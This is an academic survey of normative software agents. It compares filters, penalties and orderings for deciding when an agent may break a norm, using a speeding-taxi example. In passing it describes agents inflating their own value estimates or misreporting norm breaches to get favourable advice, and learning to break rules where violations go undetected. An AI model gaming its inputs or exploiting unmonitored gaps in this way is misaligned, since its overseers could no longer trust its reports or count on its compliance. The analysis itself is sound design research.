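Boman had in mind what he called supersoft agents, programs that can represent and evaluate vague and imprecise information. Such an agent describes a decision by listing its options, their possible consequences, and the probability and value of each consequence. It seldom has exact probabilities and values, so it gives them as intervals. To find an option's expected value, the module multiplies the value of each consequence by its probability and adds up the results. Because the inputs are intervals, the expected value is an interval too.

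As a constructed example, suppose the taxi with the sick passenger is considering speeding. It estimates the chance of reaching the hospital in time at between 0.6 and 0.8. It values that outcome at between 10 and 16, and any other outcome at between 0 and 6. The expected value of speeding is then at least 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 and at most 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 6 = 14, and the taxi cannot narrow the range further from these estimates.

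Norms are global constraints on this evaluation, and anyone can add further constraints locally. For example, a city's speed limit would be a global constraint, to which a taxi company could add a local rule against unpaved roads. Because local constraints only add to the global ones, they can remove more options but cannot restore one that a norm has removed.

Boman also wanted agents to decide in real time. His 1997 model uses an anytime algorithm, which can stop whenever the agent needs an answer and return the best one found so far. Extra time improves the answer, though by less and less. This works for norms only if the module checks every option against them before comparing values. Otherwise, an interrupted module could recommend an option it had not yet checked.

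A related paper, *Artificial Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Intelligent Buildings* (Boman, Davidsson and Younes 2013, first appeared in 1999), places the adviser outside the agents and calls it a "pronouncer". This authoritative entity evaluates a problem on request and returns one action. The paper uses "decision module" for the alternative of building the same functions into each agent, which gives faster answers but makes every agent larger. The pronouncer normally returns the action with the highest expected utility for the agent that asked. It can also use norms to filter its advice in the interest of the group, or apply constraints that represent an aversion to risk.

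Their test site was Villa Wega, a three-storey research laboratory in Ronneby, Sweden. Each room has an agent that tries to save energy, and other agents represent the comfort of the people who use the building. The meeting room stays at 16°C while it is empty. Before a meeting, the participants' agents negotiate a temperature, and the room agent then chooses among four ways of reaching it without knowing how warm it will be outside. The pronouncer's model has five levels of outdoor temperature relative to the target and three possible results: too warm, right, and too cold. Over 10,000 runs on a 167 MHz workstation, the slowest of three evaluation tools took about 7 milliseconds on average. But the test used precise numbers, which Boman and colleagues call "awkward and unrealistic in many situations". They left imprecise values for later work, so the result does not show that the interval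 method is equally fast.

Boman and colleagues consider it extremely difficult for the agents at Villa Wega to formulate a decision problem on the spot, so designers prepare templates for the situations they expect, and the agents fill in the values. This affects deviation in two ways. An option missing from the template never appears in the advice, whatever the norms are. If the taxi's template omits handing the passenger over to an ambulance, speeding will look more necessary than it is. The agent also has some influence over the advice it receives, because it supplies the values.

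### Whether the agent may refuse the advice

Boman assumes in the 1999 version that agents follow the module's advice. The module does not guarantee this, because the agent still has to carry out the action that the module returns. Under this assumption, the filter ensures that an agent never knowingly breaks a norm the module contains. The result is close to regimentation, but the barrier is in the agent's reasoning rather than its surroundings, so a taxi that ignored its module could still drive at 70.

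At Villa Wega, Boman and colleagues require that people can always turn off a light at the switch, even if an agent has decided that it should be on. They do not give the agents a similar right to overrule the pronouncer.

Harko Verhagen and Boman discussed pronouncers more fully in "Adjustable Autonomy, Norms and Pronouncers", a paper in the collection from AAAI's 1999 symposium *Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*. They claim that normative support *increases* an agent's autonomy, because it makes accurate and consistent models of other agents feasible and so allows better predictions of what they will do.

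This makes sense if autonomy means how much an agent can do without supervision, though it sounds paradoxical if autonomy means freedom to refuse. A taxi that can count on other cars to stop at red lights can cross a junction without asking a traffic controller for permission. But this gain in autonomy comes from the other cars following their advice, and the taxi would get the same benefit if it alone were free to ignore its own. So the argument supports giving agents norms and having most of them comply most of the time, but not the stronger assumption that no agent may ever refuse.

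### Prohibitions first, preferences second

Odelstad and Boman (2018), in *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation*, give the filter an exact form. In their model, agents take turns, and each act takes the system from one state to another. Let A(ω, s) be the set of acts that agent ω can perform in state s. The norms determine which of these are prohibited, and the agent's preferences then choose among the rest:

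Δ(ω, s) = A(ω, s) \ Prohibited(ω, s)

Γ(ω, s) = { x in Δ(ω, s) : x ≽ y for every y in Δ(ω, s) }

Here Δ is the set of permissible acts, ≽ means "at least as good as" in the agent's own judgment, and Γ is the set of acts from which the agent makes its final choice. If Γ contains several equally good acts, a tie-breaking rule selects one.

Each norm links a ground, which is a description of the present state, to a consequence, which is the agent's normative position towards some condition *d* in the next state. The positions come from the philosophers Stig Kanger and Lars Lindahl. They arise from asking whether the agent may bring *d* about, whether it may remain passive about it, and whether it may bring about the opposite. At least one of these has to be permitted, which leaves seven combinations. Odelstad and Boman work out which acts each of them rules out:

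| The agent's position towards *d* | Prohibited acts |
|---|---|
| May bring it about, remain passive, or bring about the opposite | None |
| May bring it about or remain passive | Acts that turn *d* from true to false |
| May bring it about or bring about the opposite, but not remain passive | Acts that leave *d* as it was |
| May remain passive or bring about the opposite | Acts that turn *d* from false to true |
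| Must bring it about | Acts after which *d* is false |
| Must remain passive | Acts that change *d* |
| Must bring about the opposite | Acts after which *d* is true |

The choice of row changes what a speed limit requires. Let *d* be "the taxi is going faster than 50". If the taxi may only remain passive or bring about the opposite of *d*, it may not accelerate past 50, but a taxi already going 60 may continue at that speed. If it must bring about the opposite, a taxi already going 60 has to slow down.

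The algebra in the title describes how norms are related. Grounds and consequences each form a structure in which conditions can be combined with "and", "or" and "not", and some conditions imply others. Some norms therefore imply others too. "On any city road, drive at 50 or less" implies "on a wet city road, drive at 60 or less", because the first norm has a broader ground and a stricter consequence. A norm is minimal if it does not follow from a tighter one in this way. Under a condition that Odelstad and Boman call connectivity, the minimal norms determine the whole system, which should make it easier to see what changing a norm would affect.

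The running example is a team of robots that collect nuclear waste on a grid. A robot moves one square north, south, east or west, and has a protected area of nine squares centered on itself. Eight norms regulate how far these areas may overlap. One forbids two areas from ever coinciding. Another applies when two robots' areas share six squares, as happens when the two robots stand side by side, and requires a robot in that position to move so that the areas still share at least four.

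These two norms can prohibit every move available to a robot. Suppose one robot stands directly north of it and another directly east. Moving north or east would make two areas coincide. Moving south would reduce the overlap with its northern neighbour's area to three squares, and moving west would do the same with its eastern neighbour's. With all four moves prohibited, Δ is empty and there are no options for the preferences to order. The robots can reach this position through moves that the norms allow. Letting a robot stand still would solve the problem, because both overlaps would stay at six squares. The general model allows such a "pass" action, but the robots in the example do not have one.

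The example also shows that a filter can allow moves it was meant to forbid. The first of the eight norms prohibits a robot from making a move that takes its area from no overlap with another robot's area to an overlap of two or three squares. Odelstad and Boman encode this norm as a choice between several positions, but their definition of prohibited acts covers only norms with a single position as their consequence, so taken literally it never enforces the first norm. They offer a rule for combined positions that would fix this, but leave open how serious the general limitation is.

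Agents in this model cannot break the norms, but Odelstad and Boman still distinguish what an agent *can* do, which is A, from what it *may* do, which is Δ. They calculate the outcome of every act in A, because whether an act is prohibited depends on where it leads. Unlike Shoham and Tennenholtz's model, this one therefore allows a comparison between the best act in A and the best act in Δ, and the difference is how much the agent loses by obeying the norm in that situation. Only the definition of Γ keeps the agent from deviating. If Γ returned the best act in Δ when there is one, and otherwise the best act in A, the jammed robot would break a norm and move on. Odelstad and Boman suggest an extension in which an agent can choose to break a norm, which gives others the right to punish it.

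### Agents that learn norms from advice

When a module contains the norms, the agent has none of its own, so a taxi that loses its connection to the module has no speed limit. Verhagen was interested in agents that acquire norms. He called them norm-autonomous, meaning that they use norms to decide which goals are legitimate to pursue. He distinguished three ways to make a system work well while respecting its members' autonomy: central control, which gravely endangers that autonomy; internalised control, such as social laws; and structural coordination, which includes the learning of norms. A pronouncer whose advice the agents always follow is close to central control, even though the agents ask for the advice.

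If agents learn from the pronouncer's advice, it also teaches them norms. Savarimuthu, Purvis and Purvis (2008), in *Social norm emergence in virtual agent societies*, describe normative advice in the work of Boman and Verhagen as advice from a society's leader that spreads norms through the society and helps its members internalise them. A norm has spread when the agents know what the group expects, but they may know this without having internalised the norm. An agent has internalised it when the norm also guides the agent's own choices, so that a taxi, for example, would slow down even with the module switched off.

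Verhagen studied this kind of learning in simulations. A survey chapter, *(Social) Norms and Agent-Based Simulation*, counts his 2001 study among the few in which agents learn norms by communicating. In most simulations they learn from the results of their own actions, and in some by observing others. Communication has an advantage for norms about rare and dangerous situations. A taxi that could learn only from its own actions would have to speed past a school several times to learn why it should not. But an agent that learns from a leader's advice also learns the leader's mistakes. If the advice comes from a filter that has never recommended speeding, the agent learns not to speed but does not learn the purpose of the limit, which it would need to know to recognise when it should break the limit.

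Savarimuthu and colleagues' simulation of a society without a leader suggests what has to replace binding advice. Its 100 agents walk around a park, and half of them start out as litterers. Littering saves an agent effort but slightly harms everyone. Some of the non-litterers punish any litterer they meet, losing 0.01 from their own score each time. A litterer reforms after a certain number of punishments, which depends on its stubbornness (the paper calls this autonomy, a term Verhagen uses differently). When a quarter or half of the non-litterers were punishers, littering died out. When only a tenth were, the punishers' scores fell until they took up littering to survive, and in the end everyone littered. Everyone also ended up littering when a quarter were punishers but each punishment took 1 or more off the punisher's score.

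The simulation is simple, and the authors call their results preliminary. It also gives agents no good reason to litter, so every departure from the norm is simply a defection. Still, it illustrates that when a designer lets agents refuse advice, the society has to find enough punishers and limit the burden on them, which is unnecessary when agents always obey the filter.

### A filter, two penalties and an ordering

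To compare the designs, suppose the module in the constructed taxi example has three options. Speeding is worth 6 to 14, as calculated above, with a midpoint of 10. Stopping at an agreed place to transfer the passenger to an ambulance is worth 6 to 8, with a midpoint of 7. Driving to the hospital within the limit is worth 5 to 7, with a midpoint of 6. Only speeding breaks a norm. The module ranks options by their midpoints, so without norms it would recommend speeding.

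A hard filter removes speeding and recommends the transfer. A penalty design keeps all three options but subtracts a fixed amount from the value of any option that breaks a norm. A strict ordering lists all compliant options first, ranked by value, and then the non-compliant ones with their values unchanged.

Now suppose that no ambulance is free and that the template counts an option as feasible only if the passenger reaches medical help within 20 minutes. The taxi would take longer than that at 50, so the template excludes both compliant options.

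| Design | Advice with three feasible options | Advice when only speeding is feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Hard filter | Transfer (7), keep the limit (6) | None |
| Penalty of 2 | Speed (8), transfer (7), keep the limit (6) | Speed (8) |
| Penalty of 5 | Transfer (7), keep the limit (6), speed (5) | Speed (5) |
| Strict ordering | Transfer (7), keep the limit (6), speed (10, breaks a norm) | Speed (10, breaks a norm) |

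When violations carry a penalty, its size determines where speeding ranks among the taxi's options. Speeding comes first if the penalty is below 3, second if it is between 3 and 4, and last if it is above 4. A designer cannot tell from the traffic code which of these ranges is right, and the number is meaningful only relative to the scale on which the taxi measures everything else.

The ranking rule matters as much as the penalty. A cautious module might compare options by their lowest possible value. Speeding and the transfer would then tie at 6 without any penalty, and a penalty of 2 would put speeding last, at 4, even though the same penalty permits speeding under a different rule. Speeding has by far the widest interval of the three, so it does well under any rule that gives weight to an option's highest possible value. Wide intervals are likely to be common among deviations, because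 an agent has less experience of breaking a norm than of keeping it and can predict the results less precisely.

The strict ordering has the opposite weakness. It ranks a feasible compliant option first no matter how much better the deviation is, so the transfer would come before speeding even if the transfer were worth 1 and speeding 100. Yet when no compliant option is feasible, speeding ranks first however weak the reason for it. Suppose the passenger is healthy and late for a meeting, and the template counts an option as feasible only if the taxi arrives by ten o'clock. If the taxi can do that only by speeding, speeding ranks first. The feasibility test then determines whether the reason is good enough, though its designer may never have thought of it that way.

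The same test makes the filter look worse than it needs to. The taxi is physically able to drive at 50, and in Odelstad and Boman's model that act would stay in A. It dropped out here because the template counted an act as an option only if it would get the taxi there in time. A better template would separate the taxi's possible acts from their results, and would include pulling over and calling for help. The filter would then seldom leave the agent without options, though the best compliant option might still be a bad one.

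### Who decides, and who answers for it

With a hard filter, the people who put the norm into the module decide in advance, for all journeys, that the taxi should not speed. If the passenger dies on the way to the hospital at 50 km/h, it makes little sense to blame the taxi for weighing the emergency badly, because the filter removed the option of speeding before the taxi could weigh it. The question is whether the designers should have foreseen such emergencies. The advantage of the filter is that they can promise the public that the taxi will not choose to speed, provided that its map is up to date and it follows the module's advice.

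The filter's guarantee does not hold when it rejects every option, because the taxi must still do something. It may stop, carry on as before, or hand over to a human operator. Whoever programs this default decides what the taxi does in those cases, including whether it deviates by ignoring the module. Designers should therefore choose the default as deliberately as they choose the norms.

The designer sets the penalty for breaking the norm, but whoever supplies the values determines whether the circumstances outweigh it. An agent that supplies its own values, as at Villa Wega, can inflate them to get the advice it wants. With a penalty of 5, the taxi only has to raise its upper estimate for speeding from 14 to 19. The midpoint becomes 12.5, which leaves 7.5 after the penalty and beats the transfer. An agent that learns from experience could drift towards optimistic estimates without being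 programmed to cheat, because they get it to its destinations sooner. To determine who is responsible for a deviation, an investigator therefore needs the values given to the module as well as its advice. Inflated values don't affect a filter, but an agent can still get around one by misreporting whether an option breaks the norm.

With a strict ordering, who decides to deviate depends on how the list is used. If the taxi automatically takes the first feasible item, the designers have decided that it will deviate when it has no alternative. If the taxi or a person may choose any item, whoever chooses a deviation makes the decision and can see that it is a breach. Strict ordering is the only one of these designs that always shows both the deviation and its full value. The penalty design combines the merits of speeding and the importance of the norm into one number, so a score of 8 doesn't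 show that the option involves a breach unless the module also marks it.

A passenger, a manufacturer and a city may all have given the taxi norms, and these may conflict. Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) propose an adviser called Jiminy for such moral dilemmas. It can combine the stakeholders' normative systems, in case their joint expertise resolves the conflict. It applies rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in the given context only if its other methods fail. If the taxi then breaks the manufacturer's norm to keep the city's, the people who wrote those rules have made that choice. Liao and colleagues also use Jiminy to explain ethical behaviour, and an explanation could show whose norm the taxi broke and why.

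A filter is much less effective when the module advises a person. A human driver given a list that omits speeding can still think of it herself, but she then decides without the module's estimates of the time she would gain and the likelihood of an accident. An ordered list would give her that information and leave the decision, and the responsibility for it, with her. But she can be responsible only for what she had a chance to judge. A driver with a dying passenger may take the first option without reading the others. If the module overstated the value of speeding, those who built it share the blame.

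*Prognostic normative reasoning* (Oh, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2013) describes a software agent for people who are similarly overloaded, planning for several objectives at once with no attention left for norms. The agent recognises what the user is planning, checks the predicted activities against prohibitions and obligations, and provides the assistance needed to keep them consistent with the norms. Unlike filtering or ranking, this can change which options are available. In the taxi, such an assistant might notice that the driver is heading for the hospital and will soon be tempted to speed. It could call an ambulance to meet the taxi on the route, so that by the time she has to choose, the transfer is feasible and she has less reason to break the limit.

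## How an agent weighs compliance against violation

An agent that makes its own plans can weigh a norm while planning. Before the taxi sets off for the hospital, it can check which plans would get the passenger there in time, which of those break the speed limit, and what the consequences of breaking it would be. Some agents compare the plans by ranking goals against sanctions, and others by adding up gains and losses.

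### Ranking goals against sanctions

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012), in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, call an agent norm-aware if it can deliberate about its goals, norms and sanctions before it selects a plan. Their programming language for such agents, N-2APL, extends 2APL, a language for BDI agents. An organisation monitors the agents and sends each one its current obligations and prohibitions, with the sanction for breaking each and a deadline for each obligation. In their example, a conference reviewer must return a review on time or be blacklisted. If a family emergency with a tighter deadline comes up, the reviewer may rationally miss the review deadline.

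The programmer ranks the agent's goals and the sanctions it wants to avoid in a single order of priority. An obligation becomes a goal with the same priority as avoiding its sanction, and a prohibition gets its priority in the same way. The agent then considers its plans from highest to lowest priority. It drops any plan that cannot finish by its deadline or that breaks a prohibition ranked above the plan's goal. A plan that needs the agent's undivided attention must also fit around more important plans already scheduled.

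Suppose the taxi ranks getting the passenger to hospital within 20 minutes above avoiding a fine, and avoiding a fine above picking up its next customer by ten o'clock. Driving at 50 would take 25 minutes, so the lawful plan misses the deadline. The plan to drive at 70 takes about 18 minutes and stays in the schedule because its goal outranks the fine. After the hospital, the taxi drops a plan to speed to the next customer, because the fine outranks that goal, and goes back to complying. The programmer only has to rank the goals and the fine, without assigning them numerical values.

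Under a pure ranking, achieving one goal always counts for more than avoiding any number of lower-ranked sanctions. If delivering a parcel ranks just above avoiding a fine, the taxi will commit ten finable offences to deliver it. Alechina and colleagues accept this drawback because a ranking makes the calculation fast. Finding the schedule with the greatest total value is NP-complete, while their algorithm takes time proportional to the square of the number of plans. However, the faster method can miss the best schedule. If one plan clashes with each of two others that are equally important and compatible with each other, the agent may schedule that plan and drop the other two. Alechina and colleagues evaluate their approach with proofs and report no experiments. One proof shows that the problem becomes intractable again if prohibitions have real-time deadlines, as in "do not enter the zone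 before 6 pm".

The algorithm also checks each plan separately, without looking for a lawful way to reach the same goal. On a clear morning, driving at the lawful speed of 50 might get the passenger to hospital in 15 minutes, but a plan to drive at 70 would still pass every test. To prevent this, the programmer can make the speeding plan available only when the taxi believes the lawful one is too slow.

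Alechina and colleagues define a "social" agent as one that ranks all its obligations above its goals, and a "selfish" agent as one that does the reverse. In *Social Power and Norms*, Lopez y Lopez (2003) had already listed simple strategies for complying with norms, including social, fearful, greedy and rebellious ones, and distinguished them from strategies that take the agent's motivations into account.

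### Marking the plans that break norms

A BDI agent usually takes its plans from a library and fills in the details, such as a route or a speed, when it needs them. Each way of filling them in is an instance of the plan, and often only some instances break a norm. Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues use this in *Nu-BDI* to interfere with the agent's reasoning as little as possible. Their architecture, also written ν-BDI, marks each step of a plan with the limits that the current norms place on it. If a norm forbids speeds above 50, the agent marks the step "drive through the zone at speed V" with V ≤ 50. The instance with V = 70 then fails the check, while the one with V = 50 remains available. The agent collects the marks from all the steps, so it finds out about a violation before it starts the plan.

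The published marking algorithm needs correcting for prohibitions with several conditions. It negates each condition and requires all the negations to hold, but it should require only that at least one condition fails. Suppose a norm forbids driving above 50 in zones numbered 3 or higher. Taken literally, the algorithm would require a speed of at most 50 *and* a zone below 3, so it would mark driving at 40 in zone 3 as a violation.

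Used alone, the marks would work as a hard filter. Meneguzzi and colleagues consider this inadequate because some tasks are impossible without a violation, and because the reward sometimes outweighs the penalty. They therefore let the agent rank plans by utility. Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, give the formula for a later version:

utility = base utility + (norms fulfilled × fulfilment weight) − (norms violated × violation weight)

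The base utility is the value of achieving the plan's goal. To count the norms, the agent simulates the plan step by step and updates the norms after each step, since its actions can bring new ones into force.

Their example is a flood. The plan is to close off area 1, evacuate its residents to another area, and send in an emergency crew from a third. One norm forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area, and another requires the crew to come from areas 2 to 4. Closing off area 1 makes area 2 unsafe, so the agent can discover the first violation only by simulating the plan. With a base utility of 0 and both weights set to 1, the six instances of the plan score as follows:

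| Evacuate to | Send crew from | Ban on unsafe areas | Duty to use a nearby crew | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 2 | Area 3 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 4 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 5 | Violated | Violated | −2 |
| Area 3 | Area 4 | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | 2 |
| Area 3 | Area 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |
| Area 4 | Area 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |

The agent chooses the only instance that complies with both norms. A weakness of counting norms is that every violation has the same weight. Among the four instances with a score of 0, moving people into an unsafe area scores the same as bringing the crew from one area too far away. If the fourth instance were unavailable, the agent would have no reason to prefer the late crew unless a designer gave each norm its own weight.

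Rewarding fulfilment causes a different problem, because an agent could gain utility by bringing norms into force and then obeying them. Here, the best instance earns one of its two points for not evacuating people to area 2, which the plan itself made unsafe. This doesn't affect the ranking, since all six instances close off area 1. Setting the fulfilment weight to 0 avoids the problem.

Meneguzzi and colleagues also suggest capping the number of violations that a plan may contain. An agent could start with a cap of zero and raise it by one only when no plan within the cap reaches the goal. The taxi would then speed only if no lawful plan gets the passenger to hospital in time, and it would also drive through a red light only if speeding was not enough. This corrects the fault in N-2APL's scheduler, because the agent always looks for a lawful plan first. The agent still needs the utility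 formula to decide whether the goal is worth a violation.

The evidence for ν-BDI is limited. Meneguzzi and colleagues claim that algorithmic analysis and empirical testing in the evacuation scenario show that it needs a reasonable amount of computation, but they publish no measurements. They also assume that every action the agent takes succeeds.

### Searching for the best set of norms to keep

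Unlike these two agents, the one in *Acting on Norm Constrained Plans*, by Oren, Vasconcelos and colleagues, decides norm by norm which ones to keep. At each step of a plan, it lists the norms that apply to the next action and considers every combination of keeping and breaking them. It discards the inconsistent combinations and, for each one left, adds the gains and losses to the utility of the plan so far. It then extends the partial plan with the highest utility. Three applicable norms give eight combinations for one action, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

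Oren and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that clears bombs from a grid under ten rules that create and remove norms. The robot gains 10 points for exploding a bomb and 5 for picking one up. It loses 100 for setting off an explosion too close and 1 for moving onto a square with a dangerous bomb. When surrounded by dangerous bombs, a robot that keeps every norm never moves. A robot that can break norms steps onto one of the bombs, losing 1 point, then gains 10 by exploding the bomb on the opposite side from two squares away, and can then continue.

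Apart from similar traps at the edges and corners of the grid, this was the only situation in which the two agents acted differently. Oren and colleagues therefore saw only a small improvement from allowing violations over randomly generated grids, and they do not give its size. This suggests that when norms suit their environment, an agent rarely needs to break them, but in those rare cases it may achieve nothing unless it can. Both agents took about 13 seconds to choose an action on a 2.4 GHz computer, which is much too slow for a taxi in traffic.

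The agent can stop the search early and use the best complete plan found so far. This saves time but favours compliance, because a violation often lowers utility at first and raises it later. Stepping onto the bomb lowers the plan's utility to −1 before the explosion raises it to 9, so the search extends other plans first.

*Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that generates plans as well as choosing among them, and that can pursue several goals at once. A plan's utility is the total value of the goals it achieves minus the penalties for the norms it violates. Shams and colleagues implemented this in Answer Set Programming, in which the user describes a problem and a solver returns the solutions. If circumstances change, the agent plans again from the state it has reached.

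In the earthquake scenario, running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a camp for survivors is worth 18. Building a shelter within 3 time units of detecting a shock carries a penalty of 5, and failing to stop the water supply within 2 time units of detecting poison carries a penalty of 10. If waiting to build the shelter meant losing the camp, the agent would gain 18 − 5 = 13 by building it during the forbidden period, which seems sensible. But the hospital needs water, and if stopping the supply meant losing the hospital, the agent would gain 25 − 10 = 15 by continuing to distribute water it knows is poisoned. This happens because the penalty of 10 is far too small to represent the harm. The agent also cannot give up both goals to comply, because a sequence of actions counts as a plan only if it achieves at least one goal.

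A designer who distrusts such numbers can have the agent compare plans by argument. In *Normative Practical Reasoning via Argumentation and Dialogue*, Shams, De Vos and colleagues treat each goal that a plan fails to achieve, and each norm that it violates, as an argument against the plan. A plan is justified if these arguments can be answered, for instance because the unmet goal or violated norm conflicts with a more important one. If the agent lacks a full ranking of its goals and norms, it picks the justified plan that achieves the most goals and breaks ties by choosing the plan with the fewest violations. The agent explains its choice to a person through a dialogue based on the same arguments.

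In one example, an employee wants to go on strike, submit a report and obtain a certificate. One plan achieves only the report and breaks no norm. It is not justified, because there is no counterargument to the objection that it gives up the certificate. Three other plans each achieve two goals. Two of them violate one norm and are the best plans, while the third violates two. The default therefore ranks goals above norms, whereas a strict ordering would put every compliant option first. Achieving a third goal would justify any number of extra violations unless the designer had ranked the violated norms above that goal.

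### Uncertain results and detection

All these planners treat the results of a plan as known. The taxi does not know whether speeding will get the passenger to hospital in time, or whether a camera will record it. A Markov decision process can represent such uncertainty. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action. With a fixed number of decisions left, the value of being in state *s* is

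V(s) = the maximum over actions *a* of [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

R is the immediate reward, P is the probability of reaching state s′, and V(s′) is the value of that state when the agent has one fewer decision left to make. In a normative version, some actions violate norms, and their possible results include detection and punishment.

Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski (2010) proposed an agent of this kind in *Reasoning about norm compliance with rational agents*. As Oren and colleagues describe it, the agent maximises utility based on the consequences of complying with or violating a norm, and represents future states of the world as Markov decision processes. The norms in that work affect the agent's ability to perform an action, whereas those of Oren and colleagues limit the values an action can take, such as its speed or location.

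Suppose that speeding in an emergency is worth 20 more to the taxi than complying, that the police detect half of all speeding, and that the fine is 4 for a first detected offence and 20 for a second. The taxi expects one more emergency after this one. If it speeds now, the expected fine is 0.5 × 4 = 2. Detection would also leave it with a record, which would reduce the value of speeding in the next emergency from 20 − 2 = 18 to 20 − 10 = 10. A half chance of losing 8 is an expected loss of 4, so the net gain from speeding now is 20 − 2 − 4 = 14. A taxi that considered only the present journey would calculate a gain of 18.

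The standard model assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in. The taxi can measure its speed and look up its record, but it cannot tell whether the passenger is having a heart attack or a panic attack, so it has to act on the probability of each.

### A threshold for deviating

The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers, and none of these papers contains it. Let *p* be the probability that the reason for deviating is real. If it is, speeding gains *B* compared with complying, after subtracting the risk to other road users. If it is not, speeding does harm *H*. The authorities detect the violation with probability *q* and impose a sanction *S*, so the expected sanction is *qS*. Finally, *L* is the loss to people who relied on the taxi to keep the limit. If complying counts as 0, the expected value of deviating is

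pB − (1 − p)H − qS − L

This is positive if

p > (H + qS + L) / (B + H)

With B = 20, H = 8, q = 0.5, S = 4 and L = 1, the threshold is 11/28, or about 0.39. The taxi should speed if it is more than about 39 per cent sure that the emergency is real. If the fine S rises to 20, the threshold becomes 19/28, or about 0.68.

The authorities may instead waive the sanction whenever the reason proves real. The taxi then expects to pay *qS* only in the cases where it was wrong, and the threshold becomes

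p > (H + qS + L) / (B + H + qS)

With a fine of 20, this is 19/38, or 0.50.

| Sanction | Threshold if the sanction always applies | Threshold with a waiver for real reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 40 | Above 1 | 0.60 |

If qS + L is greater than B, the threshold is above 1 and the taxi never speeds, even if it is certain that the passenger is dying. With these numbers, that happens when the fine is more than 38. With a waiver, no fine can raise the threshold above 1 as long as B is greater than L. The authorities can then raise the fine to deter speeding on weak excuses without also deterring an agent that is sure of a good reason.

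The formula also supports the earlier argument that the case for deviating is stronger where a mistake does little harm. Suppose a robot guide dog is deciding whether to refuse a command to cross, with H = 1, no sanction, and B and L as before. The threshold is 2/21, or about 9.5 per cent, so the robot should refuse even if it estimates only a 10 per cent chance that a car is coming.

The threshold is only as good as its inputs. It takes *B* as given and does not determine which values may count as reasons for deviating. Even if the designers agree on those values, the method has three faults.

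### Sanctions become prices

An agent that subtracts a fine of 4 treats it the same as a toll of 4. Alechina and colleagues acknowledge this in their own design, noting that the agent is "motivated by the avoidance of sanctions rather than the achievement of obligations". In N-2APL, an obligation also gets its priority from its sanction, so an obligation without a sanction would have no place in the priority order. Even their social agent ranks its obligations against each other by the sanctions for breaking them.

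Suppose the passenger offers to pay the fine. *S* falls to 0 for the taxi, and the threshold drops from 0.39 to 9/28, or about 0.32. The taxi now speeds on weaker evidence, although nothing has changed for the pedestrians. It may also speed for passengers who are merely late. If being on time is worth 5 to a passenger who is certainly late, that exceeds the combined loss of 3 from the expected fine and the lost reliance, so the taxi speeds and treats the fine as a price.

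A defender can answer that some sanctions should work as prices. If an offence does harm worth 10 to others and the authorities detect half of all offences, a fine of 20 gives the agent an expected fine of 10, so it will offend only when it gains more than that. This may be enough for a rule about stopping in a loading bay. The answer works less well for speeding past a school, because the city would have to put a price on injuries to children, and it does not want to let drivers pay to risk causing them.

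Another reply is to give the violation a cost of its own, separate from the fine. Meneguzzi and colleagues and Oren and colleagues can do this because their violation costs need not match any sanction. In the taxi example, an extra cost of 5 for breaking the norm raises the threshold from 0.39 to 0.57, or to 0.50 if the passenger pays the fine. However, a passenger's hurry could still outweigh the norm if it were great enough.

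The strongest reply is to restrict which considerations enter the calculation. If the taxi treats the speed limit as an exclusionary reason, in Raz's sense, it leaves its schedule out of *B*, so saved time cannot justify a violation, whatever the fine. The sanction still influences the few cases that fall outside the exclusion, but it no longer determines whether the taxi obeys the limit on an ordinary trip.

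### Violations that nobody detects

If *q* is 0, the sanction drops out of the formula, however large it is. Suppose that arriving early is worth 2 to the taxi. On a road with a camera, speeding brings an expected loss of 2 from fines and 1 from lost reliance, so the taxi keeps to the limit. On a road without a camera, the loss is only 1, so the taxi speeds. The norm it has adopted is therefore against getting caught, and it complies only where it has learned there are cameras.

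This objection mostly does not apply to the planners described above. Alechina and colleagues assume that the organisation sanctions every violation, and the agents of Meneguzzi, Oren and Shams subtract the full cost of a violation whether or not anyone would notice it. The fault appears when a designer adds a probability of detection to make the model more realistic. The simplest remedy is to leave that probability out of the agent's own decision and replace *qS* with *S* in the formula. With a sanction of 4, this raises the threshold from 0.39 to 13/28, or 0.46.

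This remedy is harder to apply to an agent that learns the penalties for its actions from experience. If the taxi receives fines only on roads with cameras, it will learn that speeding elsewhere carries no penalty, even though nobody programmed it to look for gaps in enforcement. Its designers would have to detect and penalize every violation during training. After training, they would also have to stop the taxi from lowering its estimate of the penalty whenever it speeds without being fined.

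A designer can also make detection certain by having the taxi report its own deviations. Then *q* really is 1, and the threshold is 0.46 without a waiver and 13/32, or 0.41, with one. An agent with a good reason loses little by reporting, and the authorities can check whether the reason was real. But the report has to come from a component that the agent cannot switch off, since an agent that decides case by case whether to report would face the same temptation.

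The loss to reliance does not depend on detection as the penalty does. A pedestrian who steps into the road expecting cars to drive at 50 is in danger from a speeding taxi whether or not there is a camera. A taxi that set *L* to 0 on roads without cameras would avoid the penalty but underestimate the harm.

### The agent's own estimate

The agent decides whether to deviate by comparing its own estimate of *p* with the threshold, and that estimate may be wrong. Suppose that 30 of every 100 passengers who ask the taxi to hurry for medical reasons have a real emergency. At a threshold of 0.39, the taxi should obey the speed limit unless it has further evidence. A taxi that puts the probability at 0.6 will speed every time, expecting to gain 5.8 per trip but losing 2.6 on average. It can't detect the error from its own reasoning, which follows the same steps as that of a taxi with accurate estimates.

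Errors in estimating *p* do not cancel out, because the taxi is more likely to speed when it overestimates *p* than when it underestimates it. Overestimates will therefore be more common on the trips where it speeds than on its trips in general, unless it has already corrected for this. Once passengers learn that the taxi speeds for anyone who reports chest pain, more of them will report it, and a smaller share of those reports will be real emergencies.

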